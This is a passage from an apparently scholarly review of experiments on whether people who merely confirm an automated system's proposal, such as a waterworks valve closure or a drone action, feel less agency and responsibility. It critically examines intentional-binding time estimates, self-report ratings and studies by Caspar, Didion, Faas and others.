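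An instruction on a screen therefore did little to reduce felt responsibility as long as people could refuse it. That is encouraging for approvers who can really refuse, but the comparison has limits. The 83% and the 89% come from different groups of people. Participants who were free to refuse also kept the money from each shock, whereas the commander earned the same amount when participants had to comply. Keeping the money might by itself have made the free participants feel more responsible. Participants also rated their responsibility, not their sense of agency.

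The participants also had no reason to think that the commander knew better than they did. Waterworks software may have data that the operator lacks, and an operator who can't judge the proposal may feel obliged to accept it even without an order.

### Distance from the outcome

When a person presses "engage" to close a valve, the software sends a command, a motor turns, and the surge passes some time later. Several experiments suggest that people feel more agency over the step right after their action than over the final one.

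Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, tested pairs of people. One person, the leader, pressed a key at a moment of their choice and produced a tone. The other, the follower, pressed their own key as soon as they could after hearing the tone. In two experiments, with 28 and 23 people analysed, leaders judged the interval between the tone and the follower's keypress to be shorter than followers did. Pfister and colleagues infer that leaders felt some agency over what the follower did.

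In the second experiment, the follower's keypress produced another tone, and leaders and followers did not differ in their estimates of the interval between the two. Pfister and colleagues conclude that neither felt agency over the final tone. They suggest that leaders may not have felt it because they knew the follower had caused the tone, because it came too long after their own keypress, or because too much had happened in between. They also acknowledge that only leaders were free to decide when to start, which could explain the leaders' shorter estimates without any sense of agency over another person.

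In the first experiment in the 2018 paper by Caspar and colleagues, the person in charge chose the content of the action as well as its timing. Women took turns as commander, agent and victim in groups of three, and the researchers analysed data from 35 of them. The commander told the agent whether to give a shock, or sat by while the agent decided. Both then estimated the delay between the agent's keypress and a tone.

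| | Agent chose | Commander chose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander's estimate | 475 ms | 477 ms |

Commanders estimated almost the same delay whether they had ordered the action or merely watched it. A further statistical test suggested that there was no difference, rather than that the experiment was too weak to find one. Yet commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5% on average when they gave the orders. When one person decided and another acted, neither person's time estimates showed the sense of agency of someone who did both. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the commanders, who only spoke, lacked the bodily signals that come with acting.

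An approver resembles the agent in pressing a key to carry out someone else's choice, and the commander in authorising something that another party then does. Adding the two losses together would be a mistake, though, because the approver does make a movement that sets off the result.

#### Instructing a computer

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first experiment ran online, and the analysis included 35 people. The participant pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In the "specific" condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the "general" condition, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. Successive events were 200 to 700 ms apart, and participants estimated one of the three intervals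 on each trial.

Their estimates showed binding between the keypress and the beep but no significant binding between the beep and the voice. Participants judged the interval between the voice and the movement to be longer than expected. Whether they or the computer had picked the direction made no significant difference. Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design. The beep separated the instruction from the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

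The second experiment, the game described earlier, removed the beep and gave the movement a purpose. The 47 people in the analysis gave estimates of the interval between the keypress and the spoken command that were on average 42 ms shorter than expected, a significant difference. Their estimates of the interval between the command and the character's movement were 31 ms longer than expected, but this difference was not significant. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome.

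The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, but both are less certain than they look. The "expected" estimate in these figures comes from a statistical adjustment for the length of each interval. After this adjustment, the errors across the whole experiment average about zero, so if the errors for one interval are negative, those for another will tend to be positive. People clearly compressed the first interval more than the second, but the two intervals also differed in other ways. The first began with the participant's own movement and ended with a sound, while the second began and ended with something the computer did. Without a condition in which participants only watched the computer play, it is hard to know how much of the difference in compression had to do with agency.

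Participants' ratings of whether they had caused the outcome are clearer. These were mostly high only when participants had specified the direction themselves. The computer spoke the command and moved the character in both conditions, so leaving those steps to the computer did not stop people from judging that they had caused the outcome. However, participants steered towards the points in 99% of the trials in which they could choose, so almost all of the high ratings concerned good outcomes. People might be less willing to say they had caused a bad outcome, even if they had specified the move.

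The general condition is the closest to confirming of these experiments on giving instructions, because the person's keypress lets something happen and the computer decides what. If this condition is a fair guide to confirming, people who confirm automated actions will tend to deny having caused the outcome, even when their time estimates look like those of people who made the choice.

Distance from the outcome can't explain the flight simulator results either. Participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message whether or not they had chosen the heading, so they were no further from the outcome when they confirmed than when they chose. Distance may explain why operators of automated systems feel little agency over remote results, including results they chose, but not why they feel less when they only confirm.

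### Another agent who could have done it

People seem to share agency with each other more readily than with machines. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall (2011), which Pfister and colleagues describe, two people each rested a finger on one end of a space bar. Either could press it whenever they liked, and the other then joined in. Both showed binding to the tone that followed, whoever had started, but only the person who started said they were responsible for the tone. Obhi and Hall proposed that the pair had formed a joint identity, so that "we" had produced the tone.

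The same researchers then replaced one of the people with a computer. According to Didion and colleagues, they did not find the same binding, but participants still judged that they had caused the tone when the researchers told them so. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that, in human pairs, people who said they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter time estimates than people who did not, but that there was no such link when the partner was a computer. That experiment found no convincing binding overall, so it is weak evidence about how much agency people feel with either partner.

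On this evidence, an approver who works with software may not get the shared sense of agency that a human colleague would provide, but may still feel less in control because the software could also act. Ciardo and colleagues (2020) had people stop a balloon from inflating before it touched a pin and burst. When a robot beside them could also stop it, participants rated their control lower than when they were alone, even though they could still stop the balloon at any time. A human partner had a comparable effect, but a mechanical pump had none. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, take this to mean that people's ratings fall only when they think the other party has intentions.

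Le and colleagues tested whether a partner needs a body to reduce a person's sense of agency. Their online participants stopped a growing circle before it turned red, and lost fewer points the later they stopped it. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a smiling face on the screen that the instructions described as an artificial partner. Bobby was a simple program that acted on 30% of trials if the circle grew large enough. In the first experiment, the 123 participants analysed rated their control at 69 out of 100 when they stopped the circle alone and 63 when they stopped it with Bobby present. They rated it at 32 when they only watched the circle stop by itself.

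A second experiment, with 102 people in the analysis, added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The ratings were 72 alone, 70 with Bobby watching and 62 with Bobby able to act. Believing that an artificial partner was present made no significant difference unless the partner could take over, which participants had seen it do.

The time estimates showed the opposite pattern. Participants compressed the interval between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour slightly more when Bobby could act than when they were alone. Le and colleagues suggest that acting was more of a choice with Bobby, because participants could leave it to Bobby to stop the circle, whereas alone they had to stop it themselves or lose the most points. This would fit Barlas and Obhi's results, but the effect was small in both experiments, and the estimates did not differ significantly between Bobby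 watching and Bobby being able to act. The evidence that time estimates depend on whether the partner can act is much weaker than the evidence that ratings do.

These experiments build on Beyer and colleagues' work with human partners, and all of them left the whole decision to the participant. They show how much a rival reduces the sense of agency of someone who makes their own choice, which in Le and colleagues' experiments was 5 to 10 points out of 100. The reduction could be even smaller for the waterworks operator, because the software can't close the valve without approval and so resembles Bobby watching. But Bobby never told anyone what to do, whereas the software has already found the surge and named the valve, which is much of what the operator would otherwise have done.

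### Is there a separate "decision-level" agency?

If an approver mainly loses choice, the standard measures may miss the loss, because they cover movements and outcomes. Kong argues for this view and proposes a third kind of experience, "decision-level agency", which is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it, whether or not any movement follows. The other two are "action-level agency", which concerns moving one's body, and "outcome-level agency", which concerns effects in the world. An operator who follows a machine's suggestion could then feel in full control of the press and its result without feeling that the decision was theirs.

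Kong's case draws on philosophy and existing research. Several philosophers treat deciding as an action, like raising an arm. Brain activity that usually comes before a movement also appears before purely mental decisions and before movements that people prepare but then hold back. In a 2021 experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, participants reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

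Researchers seldom ask approvers whether a decision felt like their own, and the proposal draws attention to that question. One difficulty with it as a theory is that Kong's definition combines originating a decision with committing to it, while confirming separates them. An operator who presses the button commits to closing the valve, but the idea came from the software. A single rating of decision-level agency would therefore mix the commitment, which the operator keeps, with the origination, which is lost.

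The other difficulty is that Kong's predictions are in tension. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI system will lower people's sense of having decided but leave measures of outcome-level agency unchanged. Kong also predicts that disturbances at the level of decisions will spread downwards and alter how much agency people feel over outcomes. The theory could therefore accommodate either a change in outcome-level agency or no change.

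The existing evidence suggests that losing the decision also reduces felt agency over the outcome. In both the flight simulator and Didion and colleagues' game, participants felt less like the cause of what happened when the machine had made the choice. There is not yet a reason to think that confirming removes only a separate sense of agency over the decision. To show that it does, an experiment would have to ask approvers about the decision, the press and the result separately, and find that only their answers about the decision changed.

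### What changes if the approver can reject or edit?

The waterworks screen could come in three versions. One has only the "engage" button, another adds "reject", and the last adds a menu for picking a different valve. Operators who accept the same proposal unchanged press the same button on all three, and the same valve closes, so any difference in felt agency must come from the options they didn't use.

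If the sense of agency depends on the number of options, operators should feel more agency with a "reject" option and still more with the menu. Barlas and Obhi's results suggest that one extra button might add too little for a small experiment to detect. But the buttons in their experiment all did the same thing, and an option that leads to a different outcome may increase agency more.

If the sense of agency depends on how easy it is to choose an action, we should expect a different result in difficult cases. An operator who is sure about the proposed valve should feel about equally in control on every screen. An operator who is torn between two valves would find the decision harder with the menu available, and so should feel less in control after accepting the proposal, not more.

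If approvers lose their sense of agency because a proposal feels like an order, the "reject" button should account for most of the improvement and the menu should add little. But operators would have to be free to use the button. If a utility reprimanded its staff for every rejection, they would be in nearly the same position as Caspar and colleagues' participants who acted under orders, even with a "reject" button on the screen.

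If distance from the outcome explains the loss of agency, nothing should change, because the software still sends the command and the valve takes just as long to close. If the presence of another agent explains it, the operator's sense of agency should depend on what the software can do alone. When nothing happens without approval, "reject" should make little difference. When the valve closes after a countdown unless the operator intervenes, the software can act without approval, and operators who press "engage" before the countdown ends should rate their control lower. Based on Le and colleagues' results, though, their time estimates might even indicate more agency, since they acted when they could have waited.

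Operators who use the menu to choose a different valve have specified what should happen, as Didion and colleagues' participants did with the arrow keys, so they should readily say that they caused the outcome. None of these experiments shows whether a smaller edit, such as keeping the software's valve but closing it only halfway, is enough to make the outcome feel like the operator's own.

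## Does intentional binding really measure agency?

Intentional binding does not measure agency well enough to rely on by itself. People tend to judge the time between their own action and its effect to be shorter than the time between two events they only observe, but researchers disagree about why. Some experiments have found as much binding without a voluntary action as with one. In others, people's sense of agency changed without any change in binding. Defenders of the measure repeated one of the best-known critical experiments and got the opposite result, so the question is still open. This matters for approvers because most of the evidence about their immediate feeling of agency, as opposed to their considered judgement, comes from time estimates.

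### Binding without a voluntary action

The original experiment compared a voluntary key press with a twitch caused by a magnetic pulse, which participants could not predict, so surprise may have produced some of the difference. Buehner (2015) repeated it with a machine that pressed the key for the participant instead. Binding was weaker than after a voluntary press but did not disappear. When Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019) made the involuntary movements as predictable in time as the voluntary ones, the difference in binding disappeared.

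Both of those experiments used the clock. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, used interval estimation, the method most automation research uses. In each of their two experiments, 43 people went through three conditions: they pressed a key when they liked, an experimenter pushed their finger down onto the key, or a tone played and nobody pressed anything. A tone played 150, 450 or 750 ms after the press or the first tone, and participants estimated the delay. In every condition, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, so participants always knew the event was coming. In the second experiment, a virtual light bulb replaced the tones.

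Kong and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. A value above 3 counts as substantial evidence for a difference, and one below 1/3 as substantial evidence against one. With tones, participants' estimates were 17 ms shorter when they pressed the key than when the experimenter pushed their finger, but the Bayes factor of 0.82 was inconclusive. With the light bulb, estimates were 7 ms longer when participants pressed the key themselves, and the Bayes factor of 0.15 favoured no difference.

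A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Kong and colleagues based theirs on the largest binding in an earlier study, about 120 ms. Someone who expected an effect of only 20 or 30 ms would find the light bulb results much less decisive. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large effect of intention but only weak evidence against a small one. Kong and colleagues also cite some evidence for an effect of intention. In a 2012 experiment, Nolden and colleagues made passive key presses predictable and still found more binding for voluntary ones at 600 ms, though not at 250 ms. But the passive movements also felt different, because the keys popped the participants' fingers upwards.

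Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested whether binding occurs when the participant doesn't move. Volunteers in a virtual-reality headset pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it while their own hand lay still, or saw the button go down by itself. A tone followed, and they estimated the delay. A device on the finger also let volunteers feel the press when only the virtual hand moved, according to a team member's NeuroBanter blog post, *Intentional binding without intentional action*. Binding was the same whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and weaker when the button moved by itself.

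In a follow-up experiment, volunteers reported a stronger sense of agency when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched the virtual hand, but their time estimates did not reflect this difference. This is stronger evidence against binding as a measure of agency than the equal binding alone, because a valid measure would also have shown equal binding if volunteers had mistaken the virtual hand's action for their own.

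#### A failed replication

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, tried to explain this result but could not reproduce it. They noticed that the estimates in the 2019 experiment drifted towards the middle of the range, as people's estimates of time often do, and suspected that this had hidden a real difference. They ran three experiments of 26 people each. The first kept the delay constant for a run of trials to reduce the drift, and the second mixed the delays as Suzuki and colleagues had. The third also replayed each participant's own recorded hand movements, as in the original.

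The table gives the average estimates from these experiments and from those of Kong and colleagues. In the middle column, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger (Kong and colleagues) or a virtual hand pressed the button (Wiesing and Zimmermann). In the last column, no hand was involved.

| Experiment | Participant pressed | Press without intention | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tones | 287 ms | 303 ms | 336 ms |
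| Kong and colleagues, light bulb | 245 ms | 238 ms | 274 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

All three of Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments found more binding when participants pressed the button than when they watched the virtual hand. The evidence became weaker as the set-up approached the original, with Bayes factors of 3,194, then 9.5, then 4.1. Their suspicion about drift was unsupported, since the difference also appeared when they mixed the delays. They now suggest that the cameras in the 2019 experiment may have tracked hands less precisely than their own hand-held controllers, but nobody has tested this.

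Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention drives binding after all. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because participants who watched the virtual hand also kept still, so the difference in binding could come from moving the arm or from the sensations of moving it. In Kong and colleagues' study, participants felt their finger go down in both conditions that involved a press, and the difference in binding between those conditions was small or absent. The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that bodily movement shortens the perceived interval and intention adds little to this effect.

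### Binding as perceived causation

The main rival account explains binding by causation rather than intention. We expect causes and their effects to happen close together in time. When the brain is uncertain exactly when two events happened, it can use that expectation to estimate their timing, so events that seem causally related are perceived as closer together. On this account, a voluntary key press followed by a tone is just one example of cause and effect, and a machine pressing a key could produce binding too.

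Earlier results from Buehner and colleagues fit this account. Mechanical causes produced binding even without human intention, while intentional actions that did not cause the second event did not. Suzuki and colleagues favour a version in which the brain combines sight, touch and hearing to work out what caused what. Their volunteers saw a hand press the button and felt the press whether or not they had moved, so they had similar evidence of a cause in both conditions.

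On this account, binding might still be related to agency, because causing something oneself is a special case of causation. If so, binding should weaken when people stop believing that their key press caused the outcome. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) created this situation in *Intentional Binding – Merely A Procedural Confound?* They first confirmed that their task produced the usual effect. Forty participants pressed a key that made a small picture change colour after 300, 500 or 700 ms, or watched a picture appear and then change colour. When participants reproduced the intervals, they showed binding for the change they had caused.

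In the second experiment, participants pressed a key and then saw a colour change in both conditions. In one condition, the pictures had been changing colour all along, so the final change looked as though it would have happened anyway. Participants reported feeling responsible for the change only in the other condition, but the intervals they reproduced did not differ between the two.

This result is also hard for the causal account to explain, since participants presumably no longer saw their press as the cause. Gutzeit and colleagues propose a more basic process, in which people group together in time any events that seem to belong to the same episode. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, and the earlier colour changes might have disturbed people's timing. But the design is closer to confirming an automated action than most experiments in this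 debate are, because someone who chooses a valve and someone who approves one also press the same button but differ in how far they see the result as their own.

### Attention and the clock

Another problem with the clock method is that participants report the hand's position, not how much time has passed. The hand moves fast, and when people can't locate an object exactly, they tend to place it where their attention is. Cao (2024), in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgement*, measured attention by how often participants detected small marks flashed around the clock's rim. When a tone played without warning, participants detected more marks after the tone than before it. When they had pressed a key to produce the tone, they were already attending to the rim before it played, which would lead them to report an earlier position.

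In Cao's first experiment, 18 people judged a tone to come 79 ms too early when they had caused it and 34 ms too late when the computer had played it, a binding effect of 113 ms. Another experiment compared the key press with a vibration on the finger 250 ms before the tone. Participants could predict the tone from the vibration, as they could from a key press, but they did nothing to cause it. They judged the tone to come 65 ms too early after a key press and 41 ms too early after a vibration, a difference that was not significant among the 39 people analysed.

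Cao also built a model that predicted each person's reports from where they had been attending. The predictions correlated with the actual reports at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the condition, so attention could explain much of the pattern but not all of it. A result from the original 2002 experiment is hard to explain this way. A click 250 ms before the tone should have drawn attention in the same way, yet it moved the perceived time of the tone by only 8 ms. A vibration on the finger may be a stronger cue than a click.

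Schwarz and Weller (2022), in *Distracted to a fault*, reached the related conclusion that attention to a second event may explain much of the binding that researchers measure with the clock. In the standard method, researchers compare how participants time an event that happens alone with how they time it when a second event accompanies it, and the second event may distract them. Schwarz and Weller had participants time a single key press or tone while also watching for the clock hand to change colour, a change causally unrelated to the key press or tone.

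This weakens the evidence from Barlas and Obhi's experiment with one, three or seven buttons, because choosing among seven buttons may distract people from the clock more than pressing a single button does. None of this applies directly to interval estimation, which involves no clock hand.

### Do binding and self-report agree?

If binding and ratings both measure the sense of agency, people who show more binding would probably give higher ratings. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key that produced a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, or listened to two tones with the same gap. They then held down the space bar for as long as the interval had seemed. They also rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones.

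The group showed clear binding, but the correlations between binding and ratings were only 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, and none was significant. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Random error in the binding scores can't fully explain the weak correlations, because people's scores at different delays correlated with each other at between 0.41 and 0.72. Binding also did not correlate significantly with another indirect measure, how much quieter a tone sounds to people who caused it. Dewey and Knoblich conclude that their results do not support using binding as a substitute for self-report.

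The researchers acknowledge that their participants had little reason to doubt that they had caused the tones, and that the measures might agree better if the cause were less obvious. But later studies have mostly found little correlation too. Schwarz and Weller list three that found little correlation between binding and measures of agency, and one that found some. They also cite evidence that different methods of measuring binding don't correlate with each other, and that even action binding and outcome binding, the two halves of the clock measure, don't correlate.

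Group averages can also hide how much individuals differ. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had either action binding or outcome binding in the wrong direction. Some of these reversals must be noise, but a researcher still could not safely use binding to judge how much agency a particular operator feels.

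Pfister and colleagues set out the common view that binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement of agency. Because the feeling and the judgement can differ, defenders of binding can argue that a low correlation between the two measures need not mean that either is faulty.

If this defence is right and we should expect the measures to disagree, then agreement between them can't be the main evidence that binding measures agency, as it was for Berberian and colleagues. We need another reason to connect binding with the feeling of agency. The best candidate was the difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements, but the results of Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort and of Kong and colleagues put that difference in doubt.

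A more modest defence is that binding helps to produce the sense of agency, even if it doesn't measure it. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was no stronger when participants could predict which tone they would hear. They took this as evidence against the theory that binding comes from predictions in the motor system. But they point out that binding could still help people to feel that they caused an effect, by making it seem to follow their action more closely. That may well be true, but researchers still couldn't infer how much agency someone feels from the amount of binding.

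#### Choice and prediction

Two recent works suggest that binding follows what people can predict. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that it mainly reflects how predictable the link is between moving and sensing, rather than intention or social context. In *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions*, Pech, Berry and Cleeremans separated choice from prediction in one experiment. Participants chose one of nine words on a grid, pressed the key for a word that the computer had marked, or watched the computer select one. A picture then appeared that matched the selected word always, a third of the time or a ninth of the time. According to Pech and colleagues, self-reports depended on what people chose, while binding depended on what they could predict.

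Pressing the key for a marked word is a fair model of confirming, although participants could not refuse. If Pech and colleagues are right, approvers could show strong binding while reporting little agency, because they already know from the screen exactly what will happen. Didion and colleagues' game showed part of this pattern, as participants' ratings fell when the computer chose the direction but their time estimates barely changed. The flight simulator did not show it. Participants who confirmed the software's heading knew what the aircraft would do, yet they gave longer time estimates than those who chose the heading themselves.

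### Two ways of judging the same interval

Most of the experiments on automation don't use the clock, but they vary in how they collect time judgements. In *Method matters* (2026), Silver, Tatler and colleagues compared two common methods online. Some participants typed an estimate in milliseconds, and others pressed the space bar twice to reproduce the interval. In both groups, some had pressed a key and waited for a response on screen, while others had only watched a hand press a button that later turned green. The delays ranged from 200 to 2,600 ms.

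The two methods gave different results, and at some delays opposite ones. With typed estimates, acting differed from watching at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 ms. With reproduced intervals, it differed only at 200 ms. In all of these cases, participants judged the interval to be longer after acting than after watching, which is the reverse of what intentional binding predicts. In a second experiment, some participants were told that the response on the screen came from a previous participant, and the effect of this also depended on the method and the delay.

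Silver and colleagues accept that their watching condition was flawed. The hand on the screen pressed the button instantly, whereas people who acted may have started counting when they decided to press or began to move. That could explain why acting made the interval seem longer. They argue that this flaw doesn't explain why the methods disagreed, because both used the same watching condition. The first experiment also lost a lot of data, with only 136 of its 210 participants remaining in the analysis.

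This is a particular problem for Zanatto and colleagues' finding that a computer's prompt lengthened the perceived interval by 60 ms. Their participants also worked online and reproduced intervals of 1,250 to 2,250 ms, and Silver and colleagues found that this method did not distinguish acting from watching in that range. The prompted and unprompted groups both pressed a key, so the flaw in Silver and colleagues' watching condition does not affect the comparison between them. But typed estimates might have given a different result, so the 60 ms shift is weak evidence until another method confirms it.

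### What the flight simulator can show

Much of the criticism of binding concerns experiments that compare acting with not acting. In Berberian and colleagues' simulator, this criticism applies only to the fully automatic level, where participants had no key to press. Kong and colleagues, and Wiesing and Zimmermann, found longer estimates when no hand was involved than when participants pressed, in experiments without automation. The estimates at the fully automatic level may therefore be longer only because participants did not move, which makes them poor evidence that people who confirm feel more agency than people who watch.

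The other three levels are much better matched because they share the same keypress and message. Bodily movement and the warning that a keypress gives therefore can't explain why their time estimates differed. This is the strongest point in favour of the simulator's time estimates, and general objections to binding don't refute it.

Differences in attention could also explain the shorter estimates, without any difference in agency. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a standard model of how people judge time, in which an internal pacemaker emits pulses and a counter adds them up. When something else occupies a person's attention, the counter misses pulses and the interval seems shorter. Participants who had just worked out a heading had more to think about during the delay, because their heading might be wrong, while the software's would avoid the conflict. That suspense alone could have shortened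 their estimates. Missed pulses would also add up over time, which fits the finding that the estimates differed at the two longer delays but not at 750 ms.

This explanation is only a possibility. When Zanatto and colleagues gave participants letters to remember, which should also have occupied their attention, prompted participants reproduced longer intervals instead of shorter ones. But the simulator experiment did not measure attention or workload, so it cannot separate their effects from those of agency.

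#### The correlation of −0.84

The correlation between time estimates and ratings that Berberian and colleagues offer in support of binding is an average over 13 participants. Each participant's correlation rests on only four points, one for each level of automation. An invented participant shows why that is a problem:

| Level | Average time estimate | Rating of causing the manoeuvre | Steps the participant performed |
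|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.4 s | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 s | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between this participant's time estimates and ratings is −0.98. The correlation between the time estimates and the number of steps is also −0.98, although a count of steps doesn't measure an experience. With four points, a single correlation has to be beyond ±0.95 to be significant, so −0.84 would not be significant for one person. The researchers tested the 13 correlations as a group, which shows that they were consistently in the same direction. But the separate analyses of estimates and ratings had already shown that one rises with automation and the other falls.

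To show that the two measures share a source, they would have to vary together within a level. Among people who all confirm, those who rate their agency higher should give shorter estimates, or the same person should give shorter estimates on trials where they feel more in control. The simulator data include only one rating from each person at each level, so they can hardly test the first prediction and can't test the second. Dewey and Knoblich compared people doing the same task and found almost no relationship between the measures.

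The correlations found in the simulator therefore don't contradict the studies that found none. Both results could be right if automation affects time estimates through one mechanism, such as attention, and ratings through another, such as knowing who made the choice.

### Which findings survive on self-report alone

Even without the binding results, there is good reason to think that people who confirm a machine's choice see themselves as less of a cause than people who choose. The simulator participants gave lower ratings when they confirmed a choice than when they made one. Participants in Didion and colleagues' game gave low ratings when the computer picked the direction, and those in Chen and Zhang's balloon task felt less in control when the computer specified the key. The ratings in Barlas and Kopp's experiment also support the idea that having a choice matters. Le and colleagues'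 ratings suggest that people feel somewhat less in control when a partner could act instead of them.

Confirming an automated action may well weaken the immediate feeling of agency, but the evidence for this is now poor because it depends on time estimates. Several narrower claims also depend on them, including the effect of Zanatto and colleagues' prompt, the "tipping point" in Coyle and colleagues' experiment with assisted pointing, and the suggestion that people feel agency over a computer's response but not over the final outcome. Caspar and colleagues' time estimates no longer show that orders reduce felt agency, though this problem doesn't affect their participants' ratings of responsibility.

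Self-report also has serious weaknesses, which is why researchers wanted an indirect measure. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that participants' reports of agency may reflect what they think the experimenter expects. The simulator study was open to this because every participant went through all four levels and could easily see what changed. The risk was even greater in Chen and Zhang's experiment, where participants had heard an explanation of the sense of agency beforehand. Assigning each person to a single level would make the purpose harder to guess, but people use rating scales differently, so this design would need far more than 13 participants.

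Ratings may also reflect what people know instead of what they experience. Participants in the simulator could have answered the question about causing the manoeuvre by counting the steps they had performed. Counting steps can't explain the results of Didion and colleagues' game, because participants pressed one key in both conditions, which differed only in whether they had specified the direction. But they could still have worked out from the rules that the computer had made the choice, without relying on any feeling of control.

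## Do people who only confirm feel less responsible, and do others hold them less responsible?

People feel much less responsible for a bad outcome when a machine gives them only one option, but having even two options seems to prevent this. Observers also tend to hold a person less responsible for confirming a machine's decision than for making the decision themselves. They rarely absolve the person completely, though, and how much responsibility they assign may depend on who else they can blame.

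People's sense of responsibility need not match their sense of agency, so it needs separate evidence. Researchers measure it by asking people, which makes the evidence highly vulnerable to the weaknesses of self-report but largely unaffected by the doubts about intentional binding.

### One option or two

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos showing the drone's camera view and readings such as battery level and wind speed. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as a broken camera or a nearby obstacle. Six possible actions then appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

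The four groups differed in how many actions a simulated AI system let them choose from. One group could choose any of the six. For the others, the AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or only one. In each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

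After that crash, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. One statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", measured felt responsibility. Others covered whether participants had caused the crash, could have prevented it, could have foreseen it, and understood why it happened.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also saw themselves as less of a cause and felt they knew less about what had happened. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six options. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized differences but could have missed smaller ones.

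Faas and colleagues compared the groups by ranking everyone's answers together. Dividing their test statistic by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the number of options accounts for. This share is 36% (98.87/273) for felt responsibility, 21% for perceived causation and only 7% for perceived knowledge. So confusion about the crash was not the main reason the one-option group felt less responsible.

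This fits Caspar and colleagues' results on instructions that people could refuse. It also fits Barlas and Obhi's data, which hint that having any choice at all matters more than having many options.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports how free participants in the same experiment felt to make their own decisions. After the first flight, the one-option group averaged 4.3 out of 7, slightly below the other groups' 4.5 to 4.8. After the fifth, it averaged 4.1, compared with 4.8 to 5.1 for the others. The researchers asked about responsibility only once, at the end, so we don't know whether it changes in the same way. If it does, someone who approves proposals all day may lose more of it than a short experiment can show.

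### Did the one-option group misjudge their part?

People who could only confirm were probably right to see themselves as less of a cause of the drone's loss. Nothing they could have done on the tenth flight, including rejecting the one available action, would have saved it. People in the other groups may have been mistaken to see themselves as more of a cause, since none of their options would have worked either. That mistake would be reasonable, because every earlier flight had had a right answer.

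Nobody had a meaningful choice on the flight they were rating, though the other groups had a choice that looked meaningful. Faas and colleagues' conclusion that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice is therefore not quite right. The researchers warn that designers could exploit the effect of an apparent choice by giving people "pseudo-choices". They suggest that rejecting every action was one, because it couldn't resolve the situation. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of their decisions.

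The groups also had different track records by the tenth flight. People with one option had seen the drone survive whenever they pressed the only available button, so the crash looked like the AI's first failure. People with more options had made more mistakes and had read after each one why the drone crashed, so they had good reason to suspect that they had made another. Some of the difference in felt responsibility may come from these track records rather than the number of options.

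The experiment therefore doesn't show that approvers underestimate their responsibility. To show that, researchers would need a case in which refusing would have prevented the harm. The waterworks is such a case, because the hospital would have kept its water if the operator had refused, although the surge would have continued. A "reject" button that changes the outcome may work like a second option and leave the operator feeling quite responsible.

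But there is reason to doubt this, because the AI in the drone task removed bad actions without indicating which of the remaining ones was best. A participant with two options had to work that out alone. The waterworks software recommends one valve, so an operator who accepts its advice may feel less responsible even with other options on the screen.

It is also unclear whether the one-option group held the AI or its developer more responsible. If people thought of responsibility as a fixed amount to share out, this group should have assigned more of it to one or both of them. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not differ either, but the results include a small significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups and do not state which group gave the higher ratings.

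Faas and colleagues infer from these ratings that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, a being that can deserve praise or blame. This is thin evidence, because participants only rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", and people would also say that faulty brakes were responsible for a crash.

### Advice in morally difficult decisions

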